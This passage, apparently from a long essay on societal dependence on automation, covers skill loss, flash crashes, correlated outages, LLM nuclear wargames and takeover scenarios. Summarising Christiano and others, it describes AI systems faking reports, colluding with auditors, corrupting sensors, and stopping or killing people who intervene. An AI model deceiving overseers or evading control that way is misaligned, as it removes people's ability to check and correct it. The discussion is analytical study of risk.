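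None of these people ran a power station or analysed military drone video. The pilots are probably the closest comparison for control-room staff, since both supervise machines that seldom fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about the loss of manual skills, and also that industrial staff may lack the expertise to fix an AI system that malfunctions, but both warnings are advice, not measured results.

### What an organisation loses

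Even a skilled operator cannot run a network alone. She needs colleagues to cover the other shifts, an up-to-date manual, switches that work by hand, and a supplier who still makes parts for them. A utility can lose each of these through reasonable decisions to save money. It may leave a post empty when someone retires, stop updating procedures that nobody uses, and scrap the old control panel and its spare parts. Once enough customers have done the same, the supplier stops making the parts.

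Each of these cuts takes one decision and perhaps a few months' notice. Rebuilding is slower, mainly because experts can teach only a few people at a time. Suppose a utility needs 12 people who can run the grid by hand, the job takes five years to learn, and each expert, including those newly trained, can train one person at a time. If the utility has kept four experts, it will have eight after five years and can reach 12 after ten. If it has kept only one, it will need 20 years, and that expert will probably have retired by then. If it has kept none, it must hire from other utilities, which may have made the same cuts.

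Manuals help, but their writers often leave out details they do not know are important. The American nuclear weapons programme stopped making a classified warhead material called Fogbank around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the people who had made the material had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product had faults. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity found in the original ingredients. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered, and the cleaner modern process was removing it.

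The loss of training for juniors may be the hardest to notice, because AI often helps them most. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for it. That is probably right for today's patients, but working through routine cases is also how trainees become the experts who can later check the AI. Military analysts could face a similar problem. Maven spares them much of the tedious work of watching drone video, but they may have learned to recognize a half-hidden launcher by doing that work.

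In 1983, the people who monitored automatic plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. Casner and colleagues found, as their most encouraging result, that pilots kept their manual flying skills, but attributed this to how thoroughly the pilots had first learned them. They warn that the result may not hold for pilots who get less early training.

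### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close all the breakers again from their desks.

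The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The damaged control systems took much longer to repair, and the distributors worked without full remote control in the meantime.

The attack did not involve AI, but it matters here because it is a rare case in which utilities suddenly lost their control software and had to work without it. If customers had waited even a week for repairs to the control systems, their outage would have lasted 28 times as long as a six-hour one.

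Manual control helped this much because the breakers could be worked by hand and the companies still had enough crews who knew the substations and could drive to them. A more heavily automated utility might have had a longer blackout, especially if it had cut its field staff because remote control made them seem unnecessary.

The crews also had the fairly simple job of putting a familiar network back as it had been that morning. It would be harder to run a grid by hand for weeks after planners had rebuilt it around an AI forecast. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence for keeping manual switches and crews to work them, but weaker evidence that people could take over every job AI might do.

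### Which skills can go

People lose old skills all the time, and it usually does little harm. Few people can now shoe a horse or work out a square root by hand. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, quotes a commentator who accepts that society has mostly benefited from machines that deskilled people in small ways. He thinks AI is different because it can deskill people's attention, creativity and reason. The difference is not quite as clear as he suggests, since calculators and navigation computers took over some reasoning long ago. His question about where people should set the limits is more useful.

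If the less experienced Norwegian doctors turned off the AI for 100 examinations to stay in practice, they might find polyps in about eight fewer patients. An organisation that insisted on keeping every old skill would harm people for little benefit.

An organisation can let a skill go if it could always repair or replace the system before needing that skill, or if a different machine without the same weaknesses could do the job. By this test, grid operators do not need to match the software at finding the cheapest mix of power stations, because customers can put up with a few weeks of higher prices.

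Operators need to recognise when the software is badly wrong, bring the grid to a safe state, restart it after a blackout, and run a basic service until the software is back. Some also need to be able to teach these skills. The skills remain necessary even if operators use them only once in a decade.

The pilots could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, a skill that is close to obsolete. They were much worse at keeping track of their position and what should happen next, which they would need to do to catch an error by any navigation system.

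Organisations can misjudge which skills are obsolete. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars and brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. The Academy could reverse the decision fairly easily, because the method is in textbooks. A utility should be more careful about dropping a skill that only a few people close to retirement still have.

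## Shared failures and events too fast for people to stop

An operator who has kept every skill she needs still cannot stop something that is over before she acts. She has to notice the problem, decide what to do and then do it, and all of this must take less time than the problem takes to cause harm:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

Suppose a reactor will overheat ten minutes after a valve sticks. The alarm sounds after two minutes, the operator takes five to work out which valve is at fault, and a colleague takes four to reach it. They are a minute too late, though neither was slow. Engineers could save that minute with an earlier alarm, a clearer display or a motor on the valve. They could also fit a larger cooling tank, so that the reactor takes 15 minutes to overheat. Slowing the process in this way matters most when it is very fast, because people can only learn to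 react so quickly.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff from two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the plunge together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes their final findings from September 2010.

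At 2.32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The investor's program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

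For nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought much of what was being sold. Then they started selling too. Their trades raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume again, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what they were buying.

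The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, including 1.7 per cent in the last 15 seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where it trades, automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2.45:28. Selling pressure then eased and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

A human supervisor could not have met the time condition in those 15 seconds, because she would have had to notice the fall, work out whether real news explained it, and decide to halt one of the busiest markets in the world. The exchange's software only had to check whether the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a fixed range. People had already decided what should happen in that case, when they had plenty of time to think.

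The pause also gave traders more time. Their computers could still add, change and cancel orders while no trades went through, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits this with bringing buyers back. The company had an interest in praising its own mechanism, but slides the SEC (2010) published that May also show the rebound starting with the pause.

Nobody can know what would have happened without the five-second pause, and people still disagree about what caused the crash. American prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. The pause may have worked partly because no news justified such a steep fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

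An automatic stop also protects only the process it is connected to, and this pause covered only one product. At about the same moment, buyers disappeared from the markets for many individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny.

The investor's selling program ran until 2.51, well into the recovery. Its owner had 19 minutes, which was enough time to switch it off. The program was following its instructions exactly, which included nothing about price.

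### How backups fail together

The pause was useful because the software that triggered it kept working while the market failed. Organisations often install two backups to be sure that at least one will work, but they can greatly overestimate how much safety the second adds.

Suppose each backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times. Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures have a cause that disables both. That cause alone makes them fail together once in 10,000 times. If *p* is the failure rate of each backup and *β* is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, the rate at which both fail is

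*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 9,900. The table shows other cases, assuming that the shared cause always disables every backup.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two backups all fail | Three backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | once in 1,000,000 | once in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | once in 91,000 | once in 100,000 |
| 10% | once in 9,900 | once in 10,000 |
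| All | once in 1,000 | once in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures have a shared cause, adding a third backup gives almost no extra protection. Halving the shared fraction to 5 per cent would help far more, because both backups would fail together only about once in 19,600 times. The organisation can only do this if it knows what its backups have in common.

Buyers can find it hard to tell whether two AI products depend on the same model or supplier. A utility might buy wind forecasts from one company and check them with software from another. If both companies adapted the same frontier model, the checker may accept a bad forecast because it makes the same mistake. If both rent servers from the same cloud provider, one fault there can stop both products. A faulty update can also stop both if they run the same security software. Neither company's contract with the utility has to mention these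 shared dependencies.

### CrowdStrike and two AI outages

The clearest precedent is a faulty security update, not a failure of AI. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent the update to software that many organisations use to detect intruders on Windows computers. It made the software try to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, which crashed Windows. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

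CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a computer could crash as soon as it received the file. Repairs took much longer because staff often had to visit each machine. At 15 minutes per repair, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would need 2,500 hours of work.

Some customers had stayed on an older version of CrowdStrike's software so that others would discover any faults first. They received the bad update anyway, because the version setting did not cover that type of file. An airline with booking systems in two cities could have lost both if both ran the software. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so its engineers have time to notice a fault before it reaches every customer.

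AI services fail in similar ways. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. ChatGPT produced errors for much of the day, as did the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. A customer with an Anthropic account could have switched to Claude.

AI systems from rival companies can fail together if they depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for a large share of the internet, changed the permissions on a database. The change doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software needed, and the software crashed because the file was over its size limit. ChatGPT and Claude both had problems for several hours, although the models themselves were working. Most of their users could wait, but a control room that kept one in case the other failed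 would have had no backup.

### When both sides automate

In the 2010 crash, sellers accidentally triggered each other's sales. In a military crisis, each side watches the other for signs of attack and intends to respond, so automated systems could trigger each other's responses in a similar way, with worse results.

Suppose two countries use software to position drones and missile launchers along a border. One side's software detects extra drones and moves launchers forward. The other side's software treats this as preparation for an attack and sends more drones. If each side responds with 10 per cent more force than it faces, the forces will be about 17 times as large after 30 responses (1.1³⁰). At one response a day, this would take a month, giving diplomats time to find out what is happening, but at one every two seconds it would take a minute, which is probably too short for an officer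 to reach a minister by phone.

The confrontation escalates because each side follows a rule that answers force with more force, and the danger is that people have no time to change the rule once they see its effects. If each side responded just as fast but with 10 per cent less force than it faced, the confrontation would shrink to about 4 per cent of its original size in the same minute. Neither side can test this in advance, because the outcome depends on how its software interacts with software the enemy keeps secret.

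There is no public record of a war starting this way, so the risk remains a forecast. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take it seriously because military AI combines speed, autonomy and unpredictable behaviour. They also note that the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through shared data and AI includes connecting nuclear command and communications to the same network. People could still decide whether to launch, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of that decision, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But those people may have only minutes to decide, and may depend on AI for information about what is happening.

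### Early wargames with language models

Researchers have used wargames to study how language models behave in such crises. Concern about automation in wargames predates these models. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute, cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models lead imaginary countries. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another language model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which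 companies have long since replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led an imaginary nuclear power in games against the other models or a copy of itself (21 games, 329 turns in total). On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

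In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for military targets in a limited area. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. In games without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won three-quarters of them. A company that tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous. But Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of other details in the scenarios.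 In one scenario with a deadline, both sides were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation too. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Random accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident escalated a less aggressive choice by GPT-5.2.

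*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for including these 46 accidents in the models' totals. The criticism is fair and matters most for the count of all-out wars. It matters less for tactical strikes, because the models also ordered those deliberately and gave reasons.

The post also points out that, by Payne's figures, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. This is consistent with nuclear use in almost every game. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 actions by the two sides. If each action had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 96 per cent of games would contain at least one. The 95 per cent figure is therefore the share of long crises that went nuclear, which is much higher than the chance that a model would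 recommend a strike when asked once.

### Tests of single decisions

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, came closest to a replication, though they used a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the situation. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

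Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models threatened nuclear use in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers. These results look far more reassuring than Payne's partly because they measure single answers instead of whole games. With a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on each of 31 decisions, almost half of all games would include one. Jensen and colleagues did not reward escalation or let a crisis build up over many turns, which probably matters as well.

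The models' advice often changed when the same question was repeated. Each question was asked five times with only the order of the options varied, and all five answers agreed in just 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Asking five times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers would not prove that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

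The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear threats and attacks made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference could be accurate, since countries have different nuclear policies. The effect of language is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a conflict and asked for their next move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent presented the decision as a board game in which launching was always the best move, so the experiment is a better test of the models' consistency than of whether they would start a war.

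#### What people can infer from the games

Human players escalate as well. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in the same four crisis simulations, such as a dispute over Greenland. Both the models and the students generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The best-matching model made the same choice as the students 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but no model matched them more than 33 per cent of the time in the second. Students are a weak substitute for generals, and the simulations were not centred on nuclear weapons. Still, the results suggest that a model whose choices resemble its users' early in a crisis may choose differently from them later.

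Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models show how the models behave but very little about how human leaders would. They suggest that models escalate partly because writers on nuclear strategy have published much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and because governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check it against the training data.

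Payne's results do not predict how a real crisis would go, but they matter because such models may influence the strategists they advise. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that armed forces already use such models to advise strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI's main effect will be on how people think about escalation. None of these studies measured that effect. To do so, researchers would have to give experienced officers a model's advice under time pressure and compare their decisions with those of officers who had no advice.

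### Petrov's judgment

People who want to keep humans in nuclear decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

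Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar had detected nothing, although it could not yet have seen missiles that far away. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

Petrov's decision is good evidence for the value of human judgment, but not for the value of delay alone. He reached his conclusion within minutes, before he could be certain. Waiting would have helped only if it brought new evidence, such as radar still showing no missiles, and only if Soviet leaders could safely wait for it. A less sceptical officer could have waited just as long and then reported an attack.

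It is also unclear how close the world came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. A computer programmed to require that confirmation would have rejected the alarm too. Unlike that computer, a person could doubt the system for a reason its designers had not written into it. People can also doubt a system wrongly, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they rejected a correct identification of an airliner.

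Petrov's reliance on a second sensor makes sense only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance on any given night, and a warning system always detects one but gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 per cent. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

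But if a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both systems, two alarms together mean only a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. An officer who believed the systems were independent would be ten times too confident. Countries could create this problem by using the same AI model to interpret both satellite images and radar, even if the satellites and radars had nothing in common.

### When faster information prevents mistakes

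Some false alarms have lasted longer than necessary because people lacked information. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. The rocket was actually for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Software that matched the radar track to the notice might have ended the alarm before it reached the president.

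In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the American warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could not make a similar check because the equipment that would have shown them more of the air traffic had not arrived.

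AI could therefore make mistaken attacks less likely by improving the detection and decision terms in the time condition. If leaders have ten minutes and need eight to confirm what is happening, they have two left to decide. Software that cut confirmation to three minutes would leave them seven. They could use the extra time to call the other side or wait for data from another radar.

This works only if leaders keep the extra time. Military planners could instead use the faster software to launch sooner, which would leave leaders with two minutes again. An enemy who expected this might put its own forces on quicker automatic alert. The extra time also doesn't help if the software is convincingly wrong, because leaders would have seven minutes but no reason to doubt it. The case for faster warning is strongest when the new information comes from a separate source and the deadline for a decision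 does not move.

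## Why competition makes it costly to withdraw

If one country uses faster warning software to strike sooner, its rival has a reason to do the same, even if both would rather slow down. Companies face a milder version of this problem when a competitor automates. How much a country or company loses by doing without an AI system depends on what its rivals are doing as well as on its own staff and equipment.

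### How lock-in happens

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained lock-in through *increasing returns*, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each buyer as more people adopt it. Engineers train on the popular product, users share fixes, and manufacturers design other equipment to connect to it. In a 1989 article, Arthur showed that increasing returns can commit a whole market to one technology largely by chance.

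Suppose power companies choose one after another between AI controllers and conventional ones. Half of them value an AI controller at 10 points and a conventional one at 7, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each earlier sale of a type adds 0.1 points to its value. At first, every company buys the type it prefers. But once AI controllers are more than 30 sales ahead, their lead is worth more than the 3 points by which half the companies prefer conventional ones. Those companies then buy AI controllers too, and every later sale widens the lead.

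If the two kinds of company arrive in random order, it will take 961 sales on average for the market to become locked in to one type of controller, and that type is as likely to be conventional as AI. If 60 per cent of companies prefer AI, lock-in will take only about 155 sales, and the market will almost certainly end up with AI. A large early customer can also change the outcome. Most American nuclear power stations use a type of reactor that the US Navy developed for submarines, and the Navy's orders gave it a head start over designs that might have worked better on land.

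The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with clearly worse technology, arguing that if something much better exists, somebody can make money by helping people switch to it. This argument works well for keyboards and video recorders but less well for a dangerous technology, because the main benefit of removing it may be a lower risk of disaster for everyone, which no company can sell.

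David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a related dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply. Opacity makes the dilemma worse because people may still be unsure what a system will do after it is widely used.

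Countries can sometimes give up a technology they depend on. Governments phased out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, after industry had relied on them for half a century. But chemical companies could offer substitutes, and no country expected to lose a war by giving up CFCs.

### Why neither side withdraws alone

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, both use automated weapons that they do not fully understand. For each country's system, both countries lose 2 points because of the risk of accidental war. If only one country has such a system, it gains 5 points of military advantage and the other loses 5. If both have one, the advantages cancel out. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

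| | B withdraws its system | B keeps its system |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws its system | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| A keeps its system | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

Both countries would be better off if both withdrew their systems than if both kept them. But if B withdraws, A gets 3 by keeping its system and 0 by withdrawing. If B keeps its system, A gets −4 by keeping its own and −7 by withdrawing. A therefore does better by keeping its system whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both keep their systems and get −4 each, although neither government has made a mistake.

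Let *a* be the military advantage and *k* the risk that each system imposes on each country. A country does better by keeping its system whenever *a* is greater than *k*. If the advantage falls from 5 points to 1, a country that is the only one to keep its system gets −1, but would get 0 by withdrawing. If its rival keeps its system, the country gets −3 by withdrawing and −4 by keeping its own. Each country would then withdraw without waiting for the other.

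The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 under President Nixon. It already had nuclear weapons, so biological ones added little to its military strength. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The treaty provided for no inspections that might have exposed it.

Inspections can change the result even when the advantage is large. Suppose both countries agree to withdraw, but one secretly keeps its system. With probability *v*, the other discovers this in time to bring its own system back, which leaves both at −4. The cheating country can expect

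3(1 − *v*) − 4*v* = 3 − 7*v*

This is less than 0 if *v* is greater than 3/7, so inspectors who would catch cheating 43 per cent of the time are good enough. In general, *v* must be greater than (*a* − *k*)/(*a* + *k*). If the advantage were 20 points instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch cheating 82 per cent of the time.

Inspections do not help a country that withdraws first. If its rival openly keeps its system, the country that withdraws still loses 7 points instead of 4, so the two have to withdraw together. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under a 1987 treaty, when they destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles, almost 2,700 in all, while inspectors from each side watched the other.

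AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count. A drone with automatic targeting switched off looks the same as one with it switched on, and a software update can restore the feature. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject voluntary pauses in AI development for similar reasons. They point out that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and they expect each side to continue in secret because neither could check on the other. They would prefer states to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. In the table, this would make it less attractive to be the only country with a system. But it is easier to threaten a few large data centres than thousands of drones already in service.

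The table also applies only if both governments see the danger. If officials believe *k* is zero, they see no benefit in joint withdrawal, since both countries get 0 either way. They may well believe this about an opaque system that has not yet failed.

### Christiano's automated economy and army

Paul Christiano's 2021 scenario describes how countries could reach a point where none dares to withdraw. In the story, AI starts to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Investors invest heavily because they are afraid of missing out. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the Pentagon uses it to decide which ones to buy. American officials worry that falling even a few years behind China would make their country militarily irrelevant.

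People soon lose the ability to evaluate the things AI designs. Managers no longer know what the robots in a new factory are doing or why one layout is better than another. Generals cannot picture a battle between billions of drones. People start to judge by results instead, and see that the factory's products sell, the investment fund pays out, and American cities stay safe in war games.

Some of the good results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted messages from the city make everything look fine.

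People respond sensibly by penalising systems for fraud that comes to light later, checking on the city by satellite and auditing the auditors. They also install enough cameras that anyone who tampers with one will appear on others. This works for a long time. But people can correct only the failures they detect, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones that no sensor records. AI systems also take over the design of the sensors. Eventually automated contractors build the army's weapons, automated purchasing systems choose them, and commanders do not understand their own army.

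At this stage people could still shut everything down while experts worked out what was going on. But a country that did this alone would fall hopelessly behind, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. The −7 in the table represents that outcome. People also train AI watchdogs to look for hidden dangers, but the more suspicious ones always report a problem they cannot explain in terms people understand. In the end the sensors fail or the machines take control of them. The reports still look excellent, and the machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

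#### What the story assumes

Christiano assumes that AI becomes so good at long, complicated projects that nobody can compete without it. He also assumes that the systems keep pursuing what training rewarded, which is a world that looks good to the people checking it. His story doesn't require them to have a secret plan from the start. In it, the world goes from seeming slightly strange to changing faster than people can follow in about three years. He guessed that this would really take between 3 and 30 years, and thought that a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have longer to solve the problems.

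He did not present the story as his main forecast. In it, making AI do what people want is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He doubted that real societies would be so competent and united, and thought they might descend into fraud and chaos much earlier. He also expected powerful AI systems to help with safety research, which the story mostly leaves out. In an earlier online discussion, he wrote that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

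The early steps are the most convincing, because people already judge many opaque systems by results and add checks after each failure. The last step, in which every independent check fails unnoticed, needs much stronger assumptions, because a single cause would have to make all the sensors fail even though people had tried to keep them separate.

### Three related accounts

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks the outcome may not depend much on which companies or systems are involved. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Companies automate management before engineering in one version and engineering first in another. In both, companies that automate less fall behind, and the network eventually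 uses up resources that people need to survive.

In another version, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business and grow rich, so stricter countries must either do the same or lose influence. By the time people ask for a shutdown, it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch explains why stopping one company might achieve little. He compares competing companies to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold back one member. For AI, changing the plan means reducing the competitive pressure on all the companies.

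Christiano objected that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently, so competition alone does not explain why it would start to harm them. This is a strong objection to the idea that automation must end badly. In Critch's story, the companies' own board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy, which partly answers the objection. But this means the damage depends on opacity as well as competition, and much of the story would no longer follow if owners could check what their companies were doing.

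Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process that they call "erosion of control". In their account, a manager first uses AI for email, then for projects, and then for supply chains too complicated for any person to run. Each step saves time or money, but it also speeds up the business until only more AI can keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and halting the systems would cut off their livelihoods. Armies are under even more pressure to keep their AI, because an army that removed it would be outmatched.

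Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure how far any of this has gone. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence Strategy*, they advise that AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command are increasingly essential to a country's strength. They may be right, but a government that follows this advice will take some of the steps they warn about, for the reasons they predict.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid provoking the soldiers who keep him in power, since they could refuse his orders. If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would lose much less by ignoring people.

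Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison is suggestive, although oil states still need soldiers and officials. So far, the wider economy shows little sign of such a change. By Kulveit and colleagues' figures, workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century.

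Besides the military and economic disadvantages of withdrawing an AI system, they argue that withdrawal may become politically harder as the system spreads, because the people who want it withdrawn may lose the leverage they need over those who run it. They also expect employers to stop training people for jobs that AI might take over soon, so an organisation's fallback could start to weaken before the AI system arrives.

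### Reasons to doubt these forecasts

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new method can spread only as fast as organisations learn to work with it. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control of it with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and failsafes.

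Slower adoption would give people more time to see problems and correct them, which weakens Christiano's story in particular. But it does not prevent lock-in. The unpopular operating systems that Weizenbaum described in 1972 became impossible to remove even though there had been no sudden leap in technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. Armed forces can adopt new technology quickly when they are losing equipment every day, as Ukraine's long-range drones show.

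*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) makes the best argument against a fully automated army. Businesses can use AI well because they have plenty of reliable data and broadly agree on what they want. In war, reliable data is scarce because enemies hide, lie and change tactics, while governments and generals disagree about their aims. An army that adopts AI therefore needs more people to maintain its data, repair its software and decide what to do with its predictions.

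Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned automated missile defence. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable only because people kept fixing it while it was in use. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and technicians in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers. A missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against weapons its programmers had never seen.

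This makes Christiano's incomprehensible army less likely, at least while enemies can surprise it. It is less reassuring about dependence, because an army that needs more people to keep its software running may still be unable to fight without that software. An air force may employ thousands of technicians because it cannot fight without the machines they maintain. Lindsay expects AI to work best in routine jobs such as logistics and administration. An army could come to depend on AI for these jobs without fielding robot soldiers, and losing it could then interrupt supplies of fuel and ammunition.

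Lindsay's argument also applies less well to narrow combat tasks. Finding a truck in drone video has a fairly clear goal, and the war in Ukraine produces new video every day. Lindsay allows that automation can succeed when a task is well defined, but he wrote before such drones were common. Their use suggests that more of the tasks in war may be well defined than he expected.

#### Owners, voters and rival AI systems

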